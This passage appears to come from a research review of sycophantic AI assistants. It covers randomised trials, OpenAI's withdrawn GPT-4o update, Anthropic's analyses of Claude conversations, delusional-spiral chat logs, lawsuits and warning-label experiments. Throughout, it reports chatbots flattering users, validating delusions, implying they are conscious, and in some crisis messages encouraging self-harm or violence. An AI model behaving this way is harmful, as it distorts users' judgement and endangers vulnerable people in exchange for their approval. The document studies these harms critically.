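Only one of the four primary outcomes showed a clear effect. People in the sycophantic group were nearly as inclined to ask the assistant for advice as to ask those close to them. On a seven-point scale, the gap between the two inclinations was 0.37 points smaller in this group.

Average satisfaction with social interactions was 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one from the neutral group would be more satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The researchers had registered this outcome in advance, but only as exploratory. They corrected for comparing several groups but not for testing many outcomes, so the result needs repeating. The paper's title includes both findings about human contact, but the finding of greater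 effort comes from the study with a single conversation, and the finding of lower satisfaction comes from this exploratory measure.

Comparison with the no-AI group cannot show whether sycophancy lowered satisfaction or the neutral assistant raised it, because that group completed only the first and last surveys, while the other groups reported their satisfaction during the three weeks. The advice result has the same problem, because the question was about each person's own assistant and the no-AI group had none.

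The null result for humility is more informative than the one for feeling understood by other people. The published p-values imply a 95% interval of about −0.10 to +0.12 for humility, so any effect was probably small. For feeling understood, the interval is about −0.23 to +0.07, so the trial could have missed a reduction as large as the one sycophancy caused in satisfaction.

People in the sycophantic group felt better after their conversations than people in the other AI groups, but their general emotional well-being was no different.

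### Did the assistant make friends seem worse?

Ibrahim and colleagues think people became less satisfied because the sycophantic assistant made them feel almost as well understood as the people in their lives did. In the neutral group, people rated others 0.56 points higher than the assistant at understanding them. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13 points.

In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, the narrower gap accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. Feeling understood by the assistant did not by itself account for the difference.

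This is weaker evidence than the comparison between the groups, because the researchers randomised which assistant people used, not the gap. The gap also depends on how well users think other people understand them, which is closely related to satisfaction. Suppose two users both rate their assistant's understanding at 5. One has close friends, rates other people's understanding at 6 and enjoys her social life. The other has few friends, rates other people's understanding at 4 and doesn't enjoy her social life. The gap predicts which of them is satisfied, even though the assistant affected both in the same way.

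The sycophantic assistant narrowed the gap mainly by making people feel better understood by the AI. If satisfaction depends mainly on how people rate other people, the analysis could find mediation even if nobody compared the assistant with their friends. People may still make that comparison, but this analysis cannot establish that they do.

Feeling understood by the AI accounted for 59% of the shift in whom people would ask for advice, finding the conversations helpful for 48% and feeling good for 34%. These estimates add up to more than 100% because they overlap. Greater certainty did not explain the shift. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the assistant appealed to people more as a companion than as a source of knowledge, though helpfulness could fit either description.

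### Getting used to it

The shift towards asking the assistant appeared early and lasted throughout the trial, so it doesn't seem to have built up with each conversation. But people felt increasingly understood by the assistant, and this feeling grew faster in the sycophantic group than in the neutral one. Their other reactions to the conversations stayed level or declined slightly.

In a larger trial, users habituated more clearly, but to friendliness rather than agreement. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations to create five versions, from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. The relationship-seeking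 versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed interest in a continuing bond. A chatbot can do all this while telling users they are wrong, so the trial did not test sycophancy.

In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points, partly because people had come to find the cold versions more engaging. Moderately relationship-seeking versions were the most popular. Overall, people found the relationship-seeking and cold versions equally helpful.

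People nevertheless showed signs of growing attachment. They were sadder when conversations with relationship-seeking versions ended, by about 6 points out of 100, and this difference grew over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. A behavioural test gave less clear support. At the end, 44% of people chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, but on average the friendly and cold versions did not differ significantly.

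If people tire of sycophancy as they do of friendliness, ratings from a first conversation will exaggerate its lasting appeal. However, people in the trial of sycophancy felt increasingly understood by the chatbot, whereas those in Kirk and colleagues' trial felt less understood over time. The trials used different models and topics, so it is hard to say whether affirmation keeps its appeal longer than friendliness.

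### Turning to AI instead of people

People may start to prefer AI for personal conversations even if nobody makes it more sycophantic. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 28-day trial run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The 981 participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers varied whether people typed or spoke to it, how expressive its voice was, and whether they discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

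Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, used this trial to study whom people wanted to talk to about personal issues. Participants' preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal. In the same paper's shorter experiments, people spent five minutes discussing an emotional experience with either an AI or a stranger, both of whom had been instructed to be supportive. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI over a stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger.

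In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Only some of the chatbots knew personal details about the user. Changes in how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed came more from repeated use than from personalisation.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether using AI leads people to see less of others. They asked 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI for either two weeks or one day, with a browser extension blocking more than 30 AI services. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became slightly less lonely (by 0.10 standard deviations) and saw more people in person (by 0.18). Two weeks after the trial, they were still less lonely.

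These people used ChatGPT mostly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. Some said that without AI, they had asked family for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. An assistant could therefore reduce people's contact with others even if it isn't sycophantic. In the sycophancy trial, by contrast, the groups with sycophantic and neutral assistants spent about the same time with others, perhaps because both groups used an assistant equally often.

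The evidence from giving up AI has its own weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and people who had agreed to give up AI may have expected to socialise more. The two-week group could earn an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for the other group. In the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% in the other group.

In a longer study, *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more socially involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with people in person, which was associated with lower well-being. But nobody assigned them to use chatbots more or less, so chatbot use may not be the cause. For example, someone whose friends have moved away may see fewer people, feel worse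 and turn to a chatbot for company.

### Well-being

Most of these trials found little change in general well-being. Kirk and colleagues found no difference in emotional health after a month between people who used relationship-seeking chatbots and people who used cold ones (0.00 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05). The narrow interval rules out all but a tiny average effect, though a few people could still have been seriously harmed. People who discussed emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

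In the OpenAI and MIT trial, participants were slightly less lonely at the end but also socialised less. The trial had no group that went without AI, so the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the time of year, caused these changes. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the trial, so the results may not apply to people who soon lose interest in a chatbot.

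People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but this may be because lonely people use it more. Fang and colleagues also reported some advantages of voice over text after adjusting for time spent. This adjustment weakens the comparison because people given a voice chatbot chose to use it for longer, so those who spent equal time with voice and text may have differed in other ways. A later paper, *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), describes the trial as finding no significant effect of the assigned conditions.

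Following an AI's advice may not make people happier. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o once, for 20 minutes. They questioned the participants again two to three weeks later. About 76% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships said they had followed its advice. Their well-being was no better than that of people who had talked to it about hobbies. Because both groups used an AI, the result does not show how either would have fared without one.

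The researchers measured how sycophantic GPT-4o was in each conversation but did not vary it. Overall sycophancy did not predict whether people followed the advice. In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow the advice when the model had flattered them more, though people who draw more flattery from a chatbot may also be more willing to take its advice.

AI designed to improve mental health may do better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which students made small gains in resilience, mindfulness and flourishing, but negative feelings such as anxiety did not change. In an experiment in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), daily texting with a companion chatbot reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly chosen peer. Participants had briefly met their peers face to face beforehand, which may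 have given the peers an advantage.

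## Records of real use: company data, chat logs and reported harms

In a trial, researchers choose the assistant and often the topics. Records of everyday use show what people ask outside a study, and they include crises too rare for most trials to capture. But they are weaker evidence of cause, because people decide how much to use an assistant and what to tell it. The main exception is the testing companies do before releasing a new model.

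### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. On Sunday, it changed the model's system prompt because of how the model was behaving, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted on 29 April, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

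A second post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes, including to memory and the freshness of the model's data. It also added a reward signal, a score that guides training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Besides paying compliments, the new version was, according to OpenAI, "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

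Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. The model also did well on the company's automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a *New York Times* investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), cites four OpenAI employees who said that people who got the new version in the test preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily. Neither post reports whether these people used ChatGPT more.

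If OpenAI assigned users at random, as is usual in A/B tests, the new version caused them to return more often. Measuring whether people return gives better evidence than asking them whether they would use an assistant again. But the update changed several things at once, so people may have come back because of the better memory rather than the flattery. The employees also gave no figures, so the difference may have been tiny.

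The complaints came from the most vocal users, so OpenAI's withdrawal of the update does not show that most users disliked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates made the model too flattering.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that GPT-5 wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by year's end. According to Fortune (2026), only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o every day shortly before its retirement in February 2026, but that could be about 100,000 people. Their protests show that some people became strongly attached to the model, but are weak evidence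 of what the average user wanted.

### Requests for personal guidance

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy in ordinary conversations. The researchers sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. A classifier then picked out 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether Claude had been willing to disagree, kept to its position under pressure, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoken frankly.

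By this standard, 9% of the guidance conversations contained sycophancy. The rate was 38% for conversations about spirituality and 25% for those about relationships. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations, but these figures imply that they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. Claude often agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. It also helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness when asked.

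People pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% on other topics. Sycophancy appeared in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic suggests that pushback and one-sided accounts make it harder for Claude to stay neutral. But pushback can explain little of the difference in sycophancy between topics. If pushback raises the rate of sycophancy by nine percentage points in the conversations where it occurs, six points more pushback would raise the overall rate by only about half a point. The one-sided accounts probably matter more, unless pushback has a much stronger effect when people discuss relationships.

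It is also unclear whether pushback makes Claude more sycophantic. A long conversation gives the user more chances to object and Claude more chances to flatter, so pushback and sycophancy could be correlated even if neither causes the other.

Anthropic used these patterns to train later models, and found about half as much sycophancy in relationship advice from Claude Opus 4.7 as from Opus 4.6. But the study measured Claude's replies, not their effects, and the researchers note that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead. In 22% of the conversations, people mentioned other support, such as friends or professionals, who may have given them a different view.

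### Conversations that could distort judgement

For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harm in 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their values, or their actions conflict with those values.

Anthropic's summary of the research gives the example of a user having trouble with a partner. Claude could agree without question that the partner is manipulative, which may distort the user's view of reality. It could tell the user to put self-protection before communication, which may displace the user's own values. Or it could write an angry message that the user sends unchanged and later regrets.

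Transcripts seldom show what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation could have one of these effects. They also looked for signs that an effect had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. These signs could appear in conversations with moderate or severe potential.

| Type of distortion | What creates the potential | Severe potential | Signs that it occurred |
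|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude validates false or doubtful beliefs, or invents information | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | The user leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | The user leaves important personal decisions or messages to Claude | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Some of this is not sycophancy. For example, an assistant can write all of a user's messages in a courtship without flattering the user. But sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude risked distorting people's view of reality. In some severe cases, it answered "CONFIRMED" to users who believed they were prophets or that strangers were following them. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the highest rate of any topic, and in less than 1% of those about software.

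These rates are rough. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. By that measure, rating a moderate case as severe still counts as agreement. Small errors also matter when the outcome is rare. If the model wrongly labelled one conversation in 5,000 as severe reality distortion, about a quarter of the cases it found would be false. On the other hand, many people who regret following Claude's advice never return to tell it, so the chat logs miss their regret.

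The team also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three types of distortion. When people seemed to have acted against their own values or judgement, the share was below average. Some had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude wrote, then said things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

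This drop partly follows from the method, because the researchers identified many of these cases by looking for regret, and people who have just expressed it are unlikely to give a thumbs-up. The reality distortion result is more informative. People who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it still rated their conversations more favourably than average, and most showed no regret.

Potentially disempowering conversations became more common in the sample of user-rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the riskiest topics. Sharma and colleagues cannot say why. Claude may have changed, people may have become more willing to confide in it, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

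They also tested whether a preference model would encourage disempowering replies. They created 360 prompts designed to invite such replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model choose the best from samples of different sizes. Choosing from larger samples did not substantially change the share of chosen replies that were disempowering. This fits experiments on user ratings, which suggested that preference training may do little to make a typical assistant more sycophantic, but it also means that such training may not correct the problem.

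### Chat logs from delusional spirals

The most detailed records of severe cases come from Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They collected 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people. Some of these people had responded to a survey about psychological harm from chatbots, others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation, and journalists referred a few. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. Most of the chats (81%) were with GPT-4o.

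About half the users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half discussed whether the AI was conscious. The researchers used a Gemini model to label the messages with 28 codes. They found sycophancy in most of the chatbots' messages, though the paper gives the share as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. The definition was broad and included restating what the user had said, which a good listener might also do. More worryingly, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and implied that they were conscious or had feelings in 21.2%.

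The chatbots responded inconsistently to people in crisis. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages, and one participant died by suicide. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. Users expressed violent thoughts towards others in 82 messages. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbots encouraged these thoughts, 17% and 33%.

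Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Moore and colleagues suggest that such messages may keep people talking, but people who are already deeply involved may also be more likely to talk about love. The researchers stress that their results are correlations.

### What a chat log leaves out

Suppose a man who has hardly slept for a week becomes convinced he has discovered a new law of physics. He spends his nights explaining it to a chatbot, which calls the discovery historic, and he ends up in hospital. His log shows a lot of flattery followed by a crisis, but this could be a case of reverse causation. He may already have been becoming manic when he opened the chatbot, and mania can make people sleep less, talk more and feel brilliant. His illness would then have led to the long conversations and the praise they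 drew.

Chat logs collected from support groups also have a selection problem. Suppose a chatbot praises similar theories from a man and a woman. The man has a crisis, joins a support group and gives his log to researchers. The woman loses interest within days and never shares hers. A study of the group would include only the man, so it cannot show how often flattery leads to a crisis.

Researchers would also need a comparison group, because the logs of people who end up in hospital could look exactly the same whether or not the chatbot's flattery put them there. Suppose 10,000 people in the man's condition talk to a flattering chatbot and 40 of them end up in hospital. If 40 out of 10,000 similar people who use a franker chatbot also do, the flattery made no difference. If only 10 do, the flattery caused about 30 of the 40 cases.

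Logs can still show what a chatbot wrote and whether it raised an idea before the user did. That is enough to identify some replies as dangerous, because a chatbot should not encourage someone's violent plans, whatever caused them.

### Lawsuits and press reports

Hill and Valentino-DeVries identified almost 50 people who went through a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Three of them died, and nine needed hospital treatment. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic*, describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the religious delusions of an Alabama woman who died by suicide. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law, an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

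These suits contain one side's allegations. In *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, Hopkins, Modi and colleagues (2026) review the wider evidence and conclude that the role of chatbots in reported deaths remains uncertain and that no direct causal link has been established. They call for independent long-term studies and for public monitoring of harms, like the systems that track side effects of medicines.

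OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many people in a population that large would have these symptoms even if they had never used a chatbot, so the estimate does not show whether ChatGPT contributed to them.

Outside researchers also have limited access to the data. Anthropic acknowledges that AI companies' published studies often address questions the companies chose themselves, and that public collections of chats may not represent normal use. In a pilot programme, it has let three outside institutions design and run studies on Claude's usage data.

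### Where the logs agree with the experiments

Records of real use and experiments agree most clearly about what people like. In experiments, people usually rate an assistant that affirms them more highly than one that challenges them, and Claude's users gave more favourable ratings to conversations that might distort their judgement. Daily use rose during OpenAI's A/B test, which suggests the same preference. However, in some experiments extra flattery did not make an ordinary assistant more popular. The other changes in OpenAI's update may explain the difference.

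The logs also suggest that sycophantic advice can affect what people do. Claude's users sometimes reported that they had ended relationships or sent messages that Claude wrote for them. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people with a sycophantic assistant reported stronger intentions to follow its advice than people with a neutral one.

The evidence about blame is less consistent. Claude sometimes called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", and users seemed to accept these verdicts. Yet in the conflict study by Ibrahim and colleagues, one conversation with a sycophantic assistant did not make people blame the other person more. A short experiment may not reproduce the severe cases in the logs, where users often kept asking for a verdict over dozens of exchanges.

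Conversations that risked distorting users' view of reality usually escalated. Users sought validation, received it and built on it, much as in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues. Conversations in which people left moral judgements or decisions to Claude more often stayed at the same level.

Experiments have mostly found small average effects, while the logs contain a few very serious cases. Both can be right, because a trial can easily miss a rare harm. If a sycophantic assistant seriously harmed one user in 1,300, a trial group of 340 people, roughly the size of those in the three-week trial, would have a 77% chance of including nobody who was harmed. At the same rate, about 770,000 of a billion users would be seriously harmed.

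## Whether users notice sycophancy and whether warnings help

Claude's users often gave a thumbs-up to conversations that risked distorting their judgement. They may not have noticed the sycophancy, or they may have noticed it and liked it. A warning would be new information only to users who hadn't noticed it.

Noticing sycophancy, trusting the assistant less and being less influenced by it are separate things. Suppose an assistant takes a woman's side in a quarrel with her brother. She may notice that it agrees with everything she writes and trust it less, but its reasons may still convince her that her brother overreacted. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of alerts about manipulative chatbots, therefore measures separately whether people flag a suspicious message, how aware of manipulation they feel afterwards and whether they go along with the decision the AI favours.

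### How people spot a flatterer

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined discussions from the second half of 2025 on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members. The researchers used 73 search terms, because many people describe sycophancy without using the word, and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments by 54,014 users.

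Users most easily spotted stock praise, such as ChatGPT calling an ordinary technical question "Beautiful". Some users deliberately tested ChatGPT. One, who was working on a start-up, proposed weak business ideas and found that ChatGPT supported those too. Others reworded a question and got the opposite answer, or compared ChatGPT's answers with those of other models, search engines and books.

These are sensible tests, because they show what the assistant does when the user is wrong or seems to want a different answer. But they can mislead, because a model may answer the same question differently by chance and users' memories are unreliable. One user recalled the April release of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as too agreeable, which is roughly the reverse of what OpenAI reported when it withdrew its April update.

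The discussions cannot show how many users notice sycophancy, because those who don't have no reason to post about it. The discussions may also leave out forms that are less visible than praise, such as accepting the user's framing.

### Flattery aimed at oneself

People recognise sycophancy quite well when researchers ask them about it directly. In the five-level test by Yu and Rau, readers agreed more strongly at each successive level with statements such as "This AI assistant is just telling me what I wanted to hear", with the sharpest rise between affirmative and sycophantic replies. Trust and perceived competence were highest for neutral or affirmative replies and fell when replies became sycophantic. The fall was clearest in workplace conflicts. In quarrels about personal relationships, readers found the most extreme flattery warmer than the level below it.

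People seem to find sycophancy harder to recognise in a live conversation about their own conduct or work. According to Stanford University, participants in the conflict experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated the sycophantic and challenging assistants as equally objective, although one took their side and the other opposed them. Most of the novices repairing faulty programs did not notice that one assistant was more agreeable, and people discussing politics tended to see sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased, as Hedrih reports.

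A likely reason is that agreement looks excessive only to someone who suspects she might be wrong. If the woman is sure her brother overreacted, an assistant that says so will seem accurate to her, even though she may want the truth. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other quality they wanted from AI.

### People who want affirmation

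Some people recognise the flattery and want it anyway. Noshin and colleagues found positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour in 10.0% of the discussions and serious concerns in 9.5%, by a rough count based on lists of emotional words. Some of the people who valued it were recovering from trauma, had low self-esteem or had few people to talk to. Many said that ChatGPT's validation had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis.

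Users also argued about this among themselves. One user was worried by an article about a woman who found ChatGPT helpful during her divorce even though it only flattered her. Another replied that this was apparently what she needed, and that outsiders didn't know what she was going through.

Noshin and colleagues conclude that trying to eliminate sycophancy entirely may be misguided. But some of what these users valued is not sycophancy in the usual sense. One, who worked in mental health, admired how GPT-4o told people that seeking help had taken courage. That may well be true, in which case the praise was warranted. These accounts are better evidence for the value of warmth than for the value of telling people they are right when they are wrong.

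### An experiment with three warnings

Ibrahim and colleagues tested warnings in a preregistered experiment with 2,610 people, published in June 2026. Everyone discussed a real conflict for eight rounds with the sycophantic assistant from the earlier live-chat study. The groups differed only in the banner above the chat, which stayed on the screen throughout. One group saw no banner, and the others saw one of these labels:

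- **AI label:** "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- **Sycophancy label:** a statement that the chatbot was AI, followed by "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- **Harm label:** the same text as the sycophancy label, plus a sentence saying that research had found this to be bad for people's relationships and well-being.

The AI label had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. Compared with no label, the sycophancy label lowered moral trust in the assistant by 0.18 standard deviations, and the harm label lowered it by 0.16. Both lowered performance trust and perceived objectivity by 0.11. Willingness to use the assistant again fell by 0.15 with the sycophancy label and 0.11 with the harm label.

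These effects are small. If you picked one person at random from the group that saw the sycophancy label and one from the group that saw no label, the person who saw the label would have less moral trust in the assistant about 55% of the time. The labels did not make people feel less understood, validated or cared for.

Neither label significantly changed how right people felt (perceived rightness) or how willing they were to make amends (repair intention). The table shows each label's difference from no label in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals. A useful warning would lower perceived rightness and raise repair intention.

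| Label | Perceived rightness | Repair intention |
|---|---|---|
| AI | −0.05 (−0.15 to +0.06) | +0.03 (−0.08 to +0.14) |
| Sycophancy | −0.08 (−0.19 to +0.03) | +0.06 (−0.05 to +0.17) |
| Harm | −0.09 (−0.20 to +0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to +0.09) |

### Which benefits the experiment rules out

Before collecting data, Ibrahim and colleagues set the smallest meaningful benefit at d = 0.15, which is about a quarter of a point on a scale from 1 to 7 if answers varied as much as in the earlier live chats. They would conclude that a label had no meaningful benefit only if the whole confidence interval lay below that threshold.

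By this standard, the AI and harm labels did not meaningfully raise repair intention, because their intervals end at +0.14 and +0.09. The other results are less conclusive. The sycophancy label could have raised repair intention by as much as 0.17, and the two explicit labels could have lowered perceived rightness by as much as 0.19 or 0.20. The AI label's interval for perceived rightness ends at the threshold.

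The two explicit labels also had almost the same estimated effect on perceived rightness, a small reduction. Combining their groups would give an effect of about −0.085, with an interval from roughly −0.18 to +0.01, so a small benefit is quite plausible. The paper's claim that the labels do not "reliably" reduce sycophancy's influence is therefore better supported than its title, which says without qualification that they do not shift it.

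There is also only limited evidence that warnings reduce trust more than influence. The harm label lowered performance trust by 0.11, which was significant, and perceived rightness by 0.09, which was not, but these effects are too similar to show that a warning affects one more than the other. The difference is clearer for repair intention, which hardly changed with the harm label, while moral trust fell by 0.16.

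Every group talked to the sycophantic assistant, so the experiment cannot show how much of its influence a label removed. The earlier live chats allow a rough comparison. People who had used the sycophantic assistant felt more in the right than people who had used a challenging one, by about 0.6 standard deviations, and their repair intention was about 0.26 lower. A label that lowered perceived rightness by 0.20 would undo a third of the first difference, and one that raised repair intention by 0.17 would undo about two-thirds of the second. But part of those differences came from the challenging assistant's criticism. If flattery alone has a much smaller effect, a label could remove most of it and still appear to do nothing in an experiment of this size. A group with a neutral assistant and no label would have shown how much influence there was to remove.

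### Other labels and a short lesson

The AI label unsurprisingly had no effect, since people who sign up to chat with an AI already know it is one. A 2026 paper by Gallegos et al. in *PNAS Nexus* suggests that such labels make little difference even when they give people new information. About 1,600 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. Some were told that an AI had written the message, some that a human expert had, and others nothing about the author. The messages shifted opinions by nearly ten percentage points on average. Most people believed the labels, but the labels did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were.

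Marvel and Ju (2026), in *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models*, tested warnings in political discussions. Ibrahim and colleagues report that the warnings did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI can cause. This agrees with Ibrahim and colleagues' own result, although people in political discussions are defending an opinion instead of their conduct.

A short lesson about AI may not work much better. Puppart and Aru (2025) had high school students solve mathematical puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Some students first read a text explaining how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it. Students followed about half of the wrong suggestions, and the text did not significantly reduce this, but it did make them ignore more of the correct ones. The experiment concerned mistakes, not flattery, but it shows that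 a warning can lower trust without helping people tell good advice from bad.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. The chatbot persuaded people less if they had read a short message warning that it was biased against their side.

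That message gave people a reason to dismiss an unwelcome correction, which may be much easier than doubting a verdict they like, as a sycophancy label requires. If so, general warnings about unreliable AI could do more to shield mistaken beliefs from correction than to protect people from flattery.

### Why trust might fall without influence falling

One of three possible explanations Ibrahim and colleagues offer for their result is that labels affect people's considered judgement of the assistant, while sycophancy works through feelings. This fits the finding that people felt just as understood with a label as without one, and it resembles the older experiments in which people saw through a store's flattery and were still drawn to the store. But in the conflict experiment that varied tone, replies in the style of a close friend did not influence people more than impersonal ones, as they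 probably would have if sycophancy worked mainly by making people feel cared for.

Another explanation is that people believe the warning but don't apply it to themselves, which psychologists call the third-person effect. The woman may accept that the assistant flatters other people and still think it is right about her brother. If so, a more specific warning might work better, such as a reminder that the assistant has heard only her side.

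The third explanation is that a label makes people think they understand the assistant, so they rely on it more. This fits the results poorly, because people who saw the explicit labels trusted the assistant less and were less inclined to use it again.

The assistant's arguments may also persuade people regardless of who made them. If it points out that the brother had cancelled on her twice before, she can distrust the assistant completely and still find this a good point. The label doesn't show her what the assistant left out, so on this view people need the missing arguments more than they need a warning.

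In the mathematical models, users can correct for flattery if they know how often the assistant agrees automatically. A label saying that it "may" agree with them doesn't include that rate, so even users who take the warning seriously have to guess how much to adjust.

### Laws in California and New York

Ibrahim and colleagues cite two pieces of legislation as examples of interest in warnings. One is California's SB 243, which became law in October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which offer humanlike social interaction, and requires operators to tell users that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who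 express suicidal thoughts. People harmed by a violation can sue.

The notice SB 243 requires closely resembles the label that had no detectable effect in the experiment. But it is meant to stop people from mistaking a chatbot for a person, not to make them sceptical of its advice. The law does not require a warning about sycophancy. The experiment tested adults in one short chat, so it is weak evidence of how a 14-year-old would respond to reminders during a long evening with a companion chatbot.

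New York's S9051, a bill from the 2025–2026 legislative session, would prohibit AI companions from using features considered unsafe for minors. It was still a proposal, in its second amended version, when Ibrahim and colleagues cited it. Such a ban would change the product, so it would not depend on users learning to discount what a chatbot tells them.

### Changing the conversation instead

Users can also try to change the assistant's replies. About 8% of the Reddit discussions that Noshin and colleagues studied were about custom prompts or instructions. People told ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning, asked what they were overlooking, or removed any hint of the answer they hoped for. One user advised asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas without mentioning that they had made you feel ill. This may leave out too much, because a doctor would want to know about the illness.

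These are users' own impressions, but experiments on the models support some of the advice. In *Ask don't tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues found that models are less sycophantic when users ask questions than when they state beliefs. In Naveed and Fain's tests, a model told to put accuracy first gave in to a persistent user much less often than the same model without that instruction.

Other users skip the compliments but still read the one-sided selection of facts, which seemed to change opinions more than validation did in the political experiments.

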